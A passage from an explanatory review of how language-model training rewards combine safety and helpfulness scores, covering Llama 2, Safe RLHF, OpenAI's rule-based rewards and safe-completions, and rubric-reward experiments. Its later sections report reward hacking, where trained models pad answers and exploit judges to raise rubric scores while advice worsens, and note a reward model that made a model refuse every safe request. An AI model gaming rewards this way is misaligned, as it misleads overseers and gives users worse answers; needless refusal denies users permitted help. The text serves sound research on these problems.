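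### Limiting what a judge can decide

Another approach is to accept that a judge will make mistakes and limit the decisions it can make. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having several methods choose from the same candidate answers. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one document. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals for the rule's lead, in percentage points.

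| Method | GSM8K, 500 questions | Rule's lead on GSM8K | HotpotQA, 300 questions | Rule's lead on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% | 2.8 (1.2 to 4.6) | 15.3% | 2.0 (0.3 to 4.0) |
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 2.4 (0.4 to 4.6) | 15.3% | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.7) |
| Judge chooses freely | 56.8% | 1.4 (−0.2 to 3.0) | 15.7% | 1.7 (0.3 to 3.3) |
| Rule limits the choice | 58.2% | | 17.3% | |

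On GSM8K, the rule beat the judge by only seven questions, and the interval for the difference includes zero. The result is also weak evidence about restricting a judge, because the rule for math never uses the judge's choice. It returns a separately calculated answer that comes with a consistency check, or the most common answer if that calculation produces nothing usable. Any gain on these problems came from the extra calculation.

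HotpotQA is a better test because the word-for-word check against the documents does restrict the judge there. The reported figures imply that the rule and the unrestricted judge differed in correctness on five questions, and that the rule was right on all five. If the two methods were equally good, a five-to-zero split in either direction would occur by chance one time in 16. The evidence is therefore borderline, even though the interval excludes zero.

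The researchers then tested the rule, without further changes, on 30 new questions. The unrestricted judge got three right, taking the first candidate got four, taking the most common answer got six, and the rule got eight. The rule kept the most common answer on 22 questions and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Thirty questions are too few to establish the size of the benefit, but the rule limits damage on any sample because the judge can overturn a correct majority answer only when its wrong choice appears in the documents and the correct answer doesn't.

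The check shows only that an answer's words appear somewhere, so the dangerous dose would pass if a document mentioned 75 ml as the size of a bottle.

Zhang and colleagues say their gated training reward failed because training eventually combines everything into one number. A selection rule avoids this by excluding an answer before the scores are used.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The main training runs used only two responses per prompt. With two, GRPO gives the better response a positive advantage and the worse one a negative advantage of the same size, however far apart their rewards are. Lowering a flawed response's reward from 0.6 to 0.1 changes nothing if the other response already scored higher. A gate therefore affects which response these runs favor only when it reverses the order of the two rewards or creates or breaks a tie.

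A smaller follow-up used four responses per prompt but ran for only 30 training steps. The model trained with the gate answered 19 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 18 for ordinary GRPO and 20 for a version that left factual support out of both the gate and the score. These differences are too small to show whether the gate was useless or the training was too short for it to help.

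## How AI companies combine safety and helpfulness scores

A company that wants a chatbot to be both useful and safe has to combine judgments of both into a single reward. The published designs mainly deal with requests whose answers someone could misuse, such as questions about weapons or theft. Their safety scores therefore mostly measure whether a response helps someone cause harm, and may not be affected by an honest mistake such as the 75 ml dose.

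### Llama 2's switch between two scores

The oldest of these designs appears in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on language models it has since replaced. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model would have had to both pick the better response and tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones. Meta also left out of the safety data every pair in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so no pair in that data trained the safety model to score a thorough but unsafe response above a safe one.

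During reinforcement learning, the reward switched between the two scores. If S is the safety score and H is the helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, then

reward = S if the prompt has a risk tag or S is below 0.15, and H otherwise.

Meta tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. It then rescaled the reward and subtracted a penalty if the model being trained drifted too far from the original model.

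On a tagged prompt, the reward is the safety score, so a thorough answer and a thin one earn the same reward if their safety scores match. On an untagged prompt, the reward is the helpfulness score unless the safety score is below 0.15, in which case the reward is the safety score. A response with 0.9 for helpfulness therefore earns 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. A response that passes the safety threshold can still earn less than one that fails it. For example, a dull, safe answer with 0.10 for helpfulness earns 0.10, which is less than the failing answer's 0.14.

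The 0.15 threshold also missed 45% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set, though 89% of the responses that scored below it were unsafe. On an untagged prompt, the missed responses would have been scored on helpfulness alone. A higher threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more safe responses.

### Safe RLHF's limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF*, a method from Peking University, penalizes harm and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. It has inspired many variants.

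Crowdworkers labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of responses separately by harmlessness and by helpfulness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Comparisons alone don't determine a zero point for the scores, so the safety labels set one. The cost model learns to give harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

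The researchers' original goal was to maximize reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce such a rule for every possible response, so they limited the average cost instead. At any point in training, a response with reward R and cost C effectively earns

R − λC,

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the price of harm. Training raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the average is below.

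Suppose a harmful response has a reward of 4 and a cost of 5, and a harmless one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −0.5. If the score is the reward minus λ times the cost, the harmful response scores higher when λ is 0.5 (1.5 against 1.25) but lower when λ is 1 (−1 against 1.5). The scoring is compensatory in both cases, but a higher λ means that more reward is needed to offset each unit of cost.

In the paper's tests, an adjustable multiplier, λ, worked better than a fixed one. The researchers tried seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high values improved either safety or helpfulness but worsened the other, and the moderate values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier alone can't explain this drop, because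 each round also added new human comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model.

### When one user's safe answer pays for another's harmful one

One weakness of an average limit is that an extremely cautious reply to one person can offset a harmful reply to another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and gives the example of a model that answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is harmful.

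They fix this by counting every negative cost as zero. The two costs become 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5 and the penalty still applies. Training pushes safe responses only toward helpfulness, because making them even safer doesn't raise their score. An unsafe response's score is its reward minus λ times its cost, and λ can only rise, up to a fixed maximum.

The researchers used two small language models to compare this per-response penalty with the average limit. The GPT-4 figures and the cost model's figures come from different mixes of prompts.

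| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Average limit | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Per-response penalty | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Average limit | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
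| Llama 3.2 3B | Per-response penalty | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with an average limit has an average cost far below zero, yet the cost model rates 23% of its responses as harmful. The per-response penalty reduced that to under 9%, and average helpfulness rose slightly.

The cost model's figures make both methods look safer than they are, because both were trained using that same cost model. GPT-4 rated over a quarter of responses unsafe even for the model trained with the per-response penalty. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that a harmful response will score below a harmless one. With λ at 0.5, the harmful response in the earlier example would still earn 1.5, while the harmless one would now earn only 1 because it no longer gets credit for its negative cost. The harmful response scores lower only when λ exceeds 0.6.

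Other researchers have changed the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one variant requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and another constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the moving multiplier and extends the method to models that also handle images.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

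OpenAI's design from 2024 is a sum whose weights come from examples of how responses should rank. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break a safety policy into simple yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response. The method also combines these probabilities into five classes that run from ideal to disallowed. The total reward is

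R = H + w1·f1 + … + wn·fn,

where H is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, f1 to fn are the probabilities, and w1 to wn are the weights. There are 18 to 23 probabilities, depending on whether the right reply is to comply, to refuse briefly or to decline with sympathy.

A response belongs to the disallowed class if it has disallowed content anywhere, however good the rest is. Although this definition works like a veto, the reward is a sum in which one term is the probability that the response is disallowed, multiplied by a weight. If the grader assigns a 40% probability that a response is disallowed, the response receives 40% of the penalty for that class.

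To find the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one harmful answer. The researchers then looked for weights that put the total reward of each better response at least one point above that of each worse one. If the helpfulness model gives the harmful answer 3 points and the perfect refusal 1, the rules must add at least 3 more points to the refusal than to the harmful answer.

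The penalty is therefore as large as the examples require, but it may be too small for other responses. If training later produces a harmful answer that the helpfulness model scores at 6, the refusal still scores only 4, even with a 3-point advantage. Larger weights reduce this risk but can make a model too cautious. When the researchers set the weights by hand, with a 20-point gap between ideal and disallowed responses, the trained model was about as safe as one trained on human safety labels, but the hand-set weights generally led to more unnecessary refusals than the fitted ones.

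Researchers on the team compared responses from three trained models without knowing which model had written each one. The prompts included 283 that the models should answer and 70 that they should refuse.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

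Training with the rules produced a slightly less safe model than training with human labels, but avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. The human-label result also depended heavily on the mix of examples. An earlier version refused every safe request in the evaluation because too few of its training comparisons ranked a refusal of a safe request as the worse response. Safety data made up only about 1% of that reward model's training data, so even a small, unbalanced set of labels can have a large effect.

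The rules fit the fever question poorly. The model should answer a parent's request for advice, and the statement most relevant to the problem is that the response is "complete and accurate". Either a wrong dose or an omission would make that statement false, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI's next published design multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. It addresses a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to decide from the request whether to answer fully or not at all. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details when asked in neutral terms how to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

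Safe-completion training judges the output instead. In a first stage, the model learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response to a safety-related prompt a reward of

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for a response that complies fully with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline, low-severity one. A response can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

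The scores below are invented to show how the product treats different responses.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer with a severe violation | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a borderline violation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Limited answer that complies fully | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

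When the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a zero on either one makes the combined score zero. Above zero, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other, so a detailed answer with a borderline violation can tie with a limited answer that breaks no rules.

The safety score a violating response needs to outscore the safe alternatives depends on how useful those alternatives are. The detailed answer outscores a fully compliant response whenever its safety score exceeds the other response's helpfulness divided by 0.9. It needs a safety score of only 0.06 to outscore the flat refusal, but more than 0.67 to outscore the refusal with alternatives. Rewarding indirect helpfulness therefore makes refusals more useful and makes it harder for borderline violations to outscore them.

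Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores treats them alike, so a refusal with no helpfulness would earn zero, the same as a severe violation. This doesn't happen often because well-reasoned refusals get some credit for helpfulness.

The veto may never apply to ordinary errors, because the safety score measures compliance with a content policy. OpenAI's evaluation covered illicit activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. If the 75 ml dose doesn't count as a policy violation, the fever answer's safety score stays at 1 and the error can only lower its helpfulness score.

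### How safe-completions performed

OpenAI compared refusal training with safe-completions in two ways. In a controlled experiment, it compared two models with a setup like o4-mini's that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other on safe-completions. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so safe-completions can't explain the whole gap between them.

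The researchers sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT use and had each model answer each prompt four times. About two-thirds of the prompts were about illicit activity. A reasoning model graded every response as safe or unsafe under the relevant policy and separately rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use (of unclear intent and open to misuse) and malicious.

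| Intent of the prompt | Controlled: safety | Controlled: helpfulness | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: safety | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Gain | Gain |
| Dual-use | Gain | Small gain | 9 points higher | Gain |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Large gain |

The helpfulness averages include only safe responses, so a detailed harmful answer can't raise a model's average. However, the averages for two models then cover different sets of responses. For example, if safe-completion training turns a harmful answer into a safe partial one, the average includes the new answer but excluded the old one.

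The large gain on malicious prompts also needs careful interpretation, because a one-point gain can come entirely from better refusals, which the training reward directly encourages. The grader gives 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for a refusal that adds safety education, and 3 for concrete, appropriate alternatives.

When the safe-completion models did give unsafe responses, the responses tended to be less harmful. A reasoning model rated their severity without seeing OpenAI's policy, and in both comparisons the ratings shifted from moderate and high toward low and negligible. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the safe-completion model was equally safe and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

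Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated grades. Three to five people judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior by their own idea of safety rather than OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |
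| o3 | 85% | 32% |

The remaining helpfulness judgments were ties. In the controlled comparison, the share of responses with the lowest safety rating was a third lower with safe-completions. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's.

These results support safe-completion training as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. The safe-completion model also learned from different examples in the first stage of training, and its reward function rewarded constructive refusals. OpenAI reported no comparison with a weighted sum or a strict gate that used the same two scores. The milder failures are consistent with multiplying by intermediate safety scores, which lowers the reward less for a small violation than for a severe one. But a model that has learned to give high-level answers might also fail more mildly under another scoring rule.

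### Weighting many safety rules

A safety score can itself combine several judgments, so its designers also have to decide how to combine them. *ENCORE*, a paper by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) from the AI conference AAAI, combines ratings on ten rules covering matters such as privacy, toxic language and discrimination. A language model rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on each rule, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the ratings. The final score is a weighted sum of the predicted ratings.

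The weights depend on entropy, a measure of how evenly a rule's ratings are spread over the possible values. In the researchers' data, rules with more evenly spread ratings agreed less often with human preferences, with a correlation of −0.93 on the combined data. Each rule therefore gets a weight proportional to e^(−E/2), where E is its entropy, so a rule whose entropy is one unit lower gets about 1.65 times the weight.

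This method reached 88.5% accuracy on the safety part of the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network trained to choose the weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, the method scored 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights.

Entropy is only an indirect sign of reliability. A rule that gave 1 to the better response in every pair and 0 to the worse one would never make a mistake, but its ratings would be split evenly between the two values, so its entropy would be as high as two values allow. The paper's theoretical argument covers only rules that fail to rate better responses higher, which is a stronger condition than having spread-out ratings.

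The weights also don't reflect severity, because a rule gets more weight when its ratings are concentrated, whether it concerns rude language or instructions for violence. As with the ten-criterion fever rubric, a response that breaks one of ten equally weighted rules still scores 0.9. If a developer used that average as the safety score that OpenAI multiplies by helpfulness, a response would have to break all ten rules to score zero and be vetoed. For multiplication to work as a veto, a single severe violation must be able to bring the safety score to zero.

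### Newer research designs

Recent research papers use several methods to prevent a response's helpfulness from offsetting its harm. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing reward. A response to a harmful prompt gets 1 if it is safe, a response to a harmless prompt gets 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse, and everything else gets 0. Helpfulness therefore can't offset harm, but a thin answer gets the same reward as a thorough one.

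*SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web, penalizes unsafe final answers and rewards helpfulness within the policy. It adds a separate reward or penalty for each search query, because an unsafe search can lead to an unsafe answer.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a weighted sum for models that handle images and text, but gives safety a weight meant to dominate the rest. Helpfulness and brevity add smaller amounts, and refusing a harmless request lowers the score. The researchers chose this design after finding that an earlier reward for finishing quickly discouraged the model from asking clarifying questions about risky requests, where they were most needed.

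Other designs let the balance vary. *Pragma-VL* (2026) predicts separate scores for helpfulness and safety and weights them according to the prompt. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) takes written safety guidelines as an input, so a developer can make the score stricter or more lenient by editing them. For example, a developer could penalize dosage errors more heavily in a medical product than in a general chatbot, provided the model can recognize those errors.

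### What companies do not disclose

It is much harder to find out which of these rules current commercial models use. In the GPT-5 system card, a document about the model's training and safety, OpenAI refers readers to the safe-completions paper. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's overall safety approach as similar to that of earlier models in the series, which suggests continuity but doesn't establish that OpenAI still multiplies the two scores. In the preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes its training data and filtering in general terms.

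Anthropic has said more about its training goals than about how it combines safety and helpfulness scores. Its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, discusses reducing refusals through "non-harmful compliance". Yuan and colleagues explain that the training favored responses that both complied with policy and were more helpful, but they give no explicit formula for combining the two. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic says that training after the initial stage aims to produce an effective assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution. That goal is compatible with a sum, a product, a gate or a single learned preference score.

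Even the relatively detailed safe-completions paper leaves out many details that matter for scoring mixed responses. It includes the evaluation prompts for grading intent, helpfulness and severity, but not the policy-specific prompts for grading safety. It defines borderline violations but gives no examples of which ones score 0.2 or 0.8. It also doesn't report how often the safety model mistakenly scores a severe violation above zero. That error rate matters because a severe violation scored at 0.3 keeps 30% of its helpfulness reward.

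## Training experiments that change how rubric criteria are combined

Companies rarely reveal enough to compare scoring rules, but academic researchers have tested some rules by training models with them. Most of these experiments keep the prompts and rubric criteria fixed, change how the verdicts on the criteria are combined into a reward, and compare the answers that the trained models write. Nearly all use small open models, and language models grade most of the results.

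### Weighted sums and holistic scores

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. For each question, a stronger language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of about seven or eight criteria on average. It labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

The researchers compared two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the summed weight of the criteria met divided by the summed weight of all criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10, without a formula for combining the criteria.

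One of their rubrics grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. A full correction would take 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, with weights that add up to 5.3. Two are essential, each with a weight of 1, and one of these is the safe dose. An answer that fails only the dose criterion earns 4.3 / 5.3, or 81% of the full reward, while an answer that meets only the two essential criteria earns 38%.

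Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, it beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. Gunjal and colleagues also tested changes to the rubrics. Training on the full rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for the essential criteria alone and 38.8% for rubrics without importance labels. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. The researchers suggest that it is hard for a language model to write pitfalls that anticipate the most serious mistakes. Another possibility is that HealthBench's overall score, itself a weighted sum, doesn't reflect the damage done by missing an essential criterion.

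### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures that damage separately with two sets of HealthBench criteria. Rubric coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on consensus criteria from physicians, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care.

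The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts, whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria. In their own method, ProRubric, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency. It then rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets all the group's requirements and the failure clause doesn't apply. A simpler version uses the same groups but keeps the criteria's original wording and has no failure clauses.

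| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
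| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Figures for trained models are averages of three training runs. Under the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. A developer who looked only at coverage would conclude that training had improved the model. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and holistic scoring and ProRubric each recovered nearly 40%. Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-8B, whose appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 under the sum, but only to 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with holistic scoring.

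In one test conversation, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The model trained with the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The first is that advice about emergency care must not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking help. The second is that the reply must either ask for missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. The ProRubric model's reply was about half as long and met both criteria.

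Unlike the example with the 75 ml dose, the long reply may contain nothing false, but its most important advice is missing or hard to find. The experiment therefore shows how adding up scores lets extra material make up for a poor decision, but provides less evidence about outright errors.

The researchers repeated the training and tested the model every 50 steps. Under the sum, most of the decline in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It reached 23.8 by step 300. With ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3.

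### What the rewards paid for before training

The edits to the untrained model's answers had already pointed to this problem, because the sum rewarded naming an item without analyzing it and barely penalized deleting the key recommendation. Adding a recommendation for an unnecessary, high-risk test also changed the summed reward by just 0.3 points, because no criterion ruled it out. The same edit lowered the reward by 1.4 points when the criteria were grouped and by 5.8 points with ProRubric's failure clauses.

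ProRubric didn't remove the incentive entirely. Naming an item still raised the reward by about 2.2 points, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 2.2. An answer without its main advice but with one more named item could still get about the same reward.

The researchers repeated the naming edit in other subjects, along with an edit that added correct, relevant but unrequested material. They also trained a separate model for each subject. The table's measure of appropriateness uses four general questions, such as whether the response deals with the main request first and avoids repetition.

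| Subject | Summed reward for naming an item | Summed reward for unrequested material | Appropriateness after training with the sum | Appropriateness after training with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Both edits raised the reward most in medicine, which also had the largest decline. In science, naming an item did not raise the reward, because the criteria required things like derivations. The researchers attribute the decline in science to the reward for unrequested material. But adding such material raised the reward more in writing than in dialogue, and the appropriateness of writing responses rose under the sum. The researchers do not explain this result, but elaboration may be less of a fault in a story than in advice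 about an emergency.

Editing answers before training is therefore an easy way to find out what raises their reward, but it doesn't reliably predict whether training will make the answers worse.

### Length, weights, drift and judges

The answers grew to almost four times their original length, which could explain their appropriateness scores. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. At 6,800 characters, they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control doesn't rule out length as a cause.

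Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the total, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalized needless tests. With these changes, appropriateness was 25.3. Increasing the weight of critical criteria further might have worked better, since tripling it would also have been too little in the earlier example with ten criteria.

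A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model being trained drifts from its starting point. The researchers tried three strengths.

| KL penalty | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weak | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| Medium | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| Strong | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

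With the summed reward, the penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. With ProRubric, the medium penalty recovered two-thirds of the lost appropriateness and kept almost half of the gain in coverage. This is arguably the best result in the study for someone who wants both appropriateness and coverage, and it depended on the penalty as well as the grouping.

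The decline also appeared under other judges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the main scores, and GPT-5.6-luna ranked the models in nearly the same order. When the two judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answer to the sum-trained model's in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. They disagreed about ProRubric, with DeepSeek preferring the untrained model's answers in 33% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 80%.

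These checks vary the judge that evaluates the finished models, but the judge that gave the rewards stayed the same and may have contributed to the decline. Before training, a judge from the same family accepted answers that DeepSeek rejected on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria. After training with the sum, it did so on about 45%. The model may have partly learned to write answers that this family of judges overrates.

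Fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The dataset's compilers had chosen each example because it had the highest rubric score of six answers. Selecting answers with a rubric was evidently compatible with good advice here, even though optimizing against one did a lot of damage. But fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 41.1% to 36.0%.

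### Why the results don't favor a strict veto

The improvement did not require a strict veto. In the partial-credit version, the judge scored each group from 0 to 3, and appropriateness was 36.3, compared with 36.8 when the judge passed or failed each group. Holistic scoring, which had no fixed veto, reached 36.7. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is no larger than the variation between training runs.

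ProRubric with a single group was the strictest version, because a response could lose the whole reward by missing one requirement. It scored 36.9 for appropriateness but had lower coverage than ProRubric with several groups. The arithmetic of hard vetoes makes tied rewards likely, and in about two-thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compared, all the rewards were identical, so the model could learn nothing from those sets.

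None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level without a KL penalty. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, so a response that fails the group of criteria about emergencies can receive points from the other groups.

The researchers conclude that the successful versions share one feature: none of them scores each criterion alone and then adds up the verdicts. But those versions also change the judge's task. In the grouped versions, the judge reads several requirements together and decides whether all of them hold. A judge that considers the answer more broadly may notice that the urgent advice is buried, even if no single criterion mentions it, but it may also be more prone to halo effects. To isolate the effect of the formula, researchers would have to combine the same separate verdicts in different ways.

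In science, grouping or holistic scoring with the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so rewriting the criteria mattered more there than changing how they were combined. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions that call for broad coverage, the weighted sum did slightly better than ProRubric (62.9 to 61.1). A sum suits such questions because leaving out one topic doesn't spoil the rest of the answer.

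### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubric training can raise scores while making answers worse. They attribute this to the judge and the choice of criteria rather than to the aggregation rule.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science prompts, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the judges' verdicts. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

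Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the problem. The three frontier models preferred the answers of the medical model trained with this judge on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

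Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics leave out too many ways for an answer to go wrong. In a sample of 500 rubrics, criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether statements are true, or that forbid something, had 8.6%. During training, answers satisfied more of the first kind (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the second kind (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). Answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't train a model on rubrics with more negative criteria.

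*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that missing criteria can't be the whole explanation, because the same criteria did less damage when the researchers combined them differently. That objection is fair, but both explanations can be true. With these weights, the rise in satisfied content criteria adds about 13 points out of 100, and the trained model would have lost only about 4 points even if it had broken every rule about truth and forbidden content. Summing the points lets the gain outweigh the loss, which is small because there are few negative criteria.

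One of the paper's own experiments also supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers added the same criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. When the criterion scores were summed, this addition raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. It also raised ProRubric's score to 43.1 and holistic scoring's to 44.1, with no loss of coverage.

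The comparison is biased toward the new criterion, because its requirements are nearly the same as those in the physicians' criteria. The judge also seems to have used it mainly to penalize padding. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers. That rose to 82% when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57% when they deleted the key sentence instead. A criterion like this might shorten the fever answer without correcting the wrong dose.

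The judges' mistakes suggest a weakness in grouping. Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found that in 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. Grouping requires the judge to check every requirement. If a group covers dose, timing and warning signs, and the judge overlooks the dose, a response that meets only the other two earns the whole group's weight.

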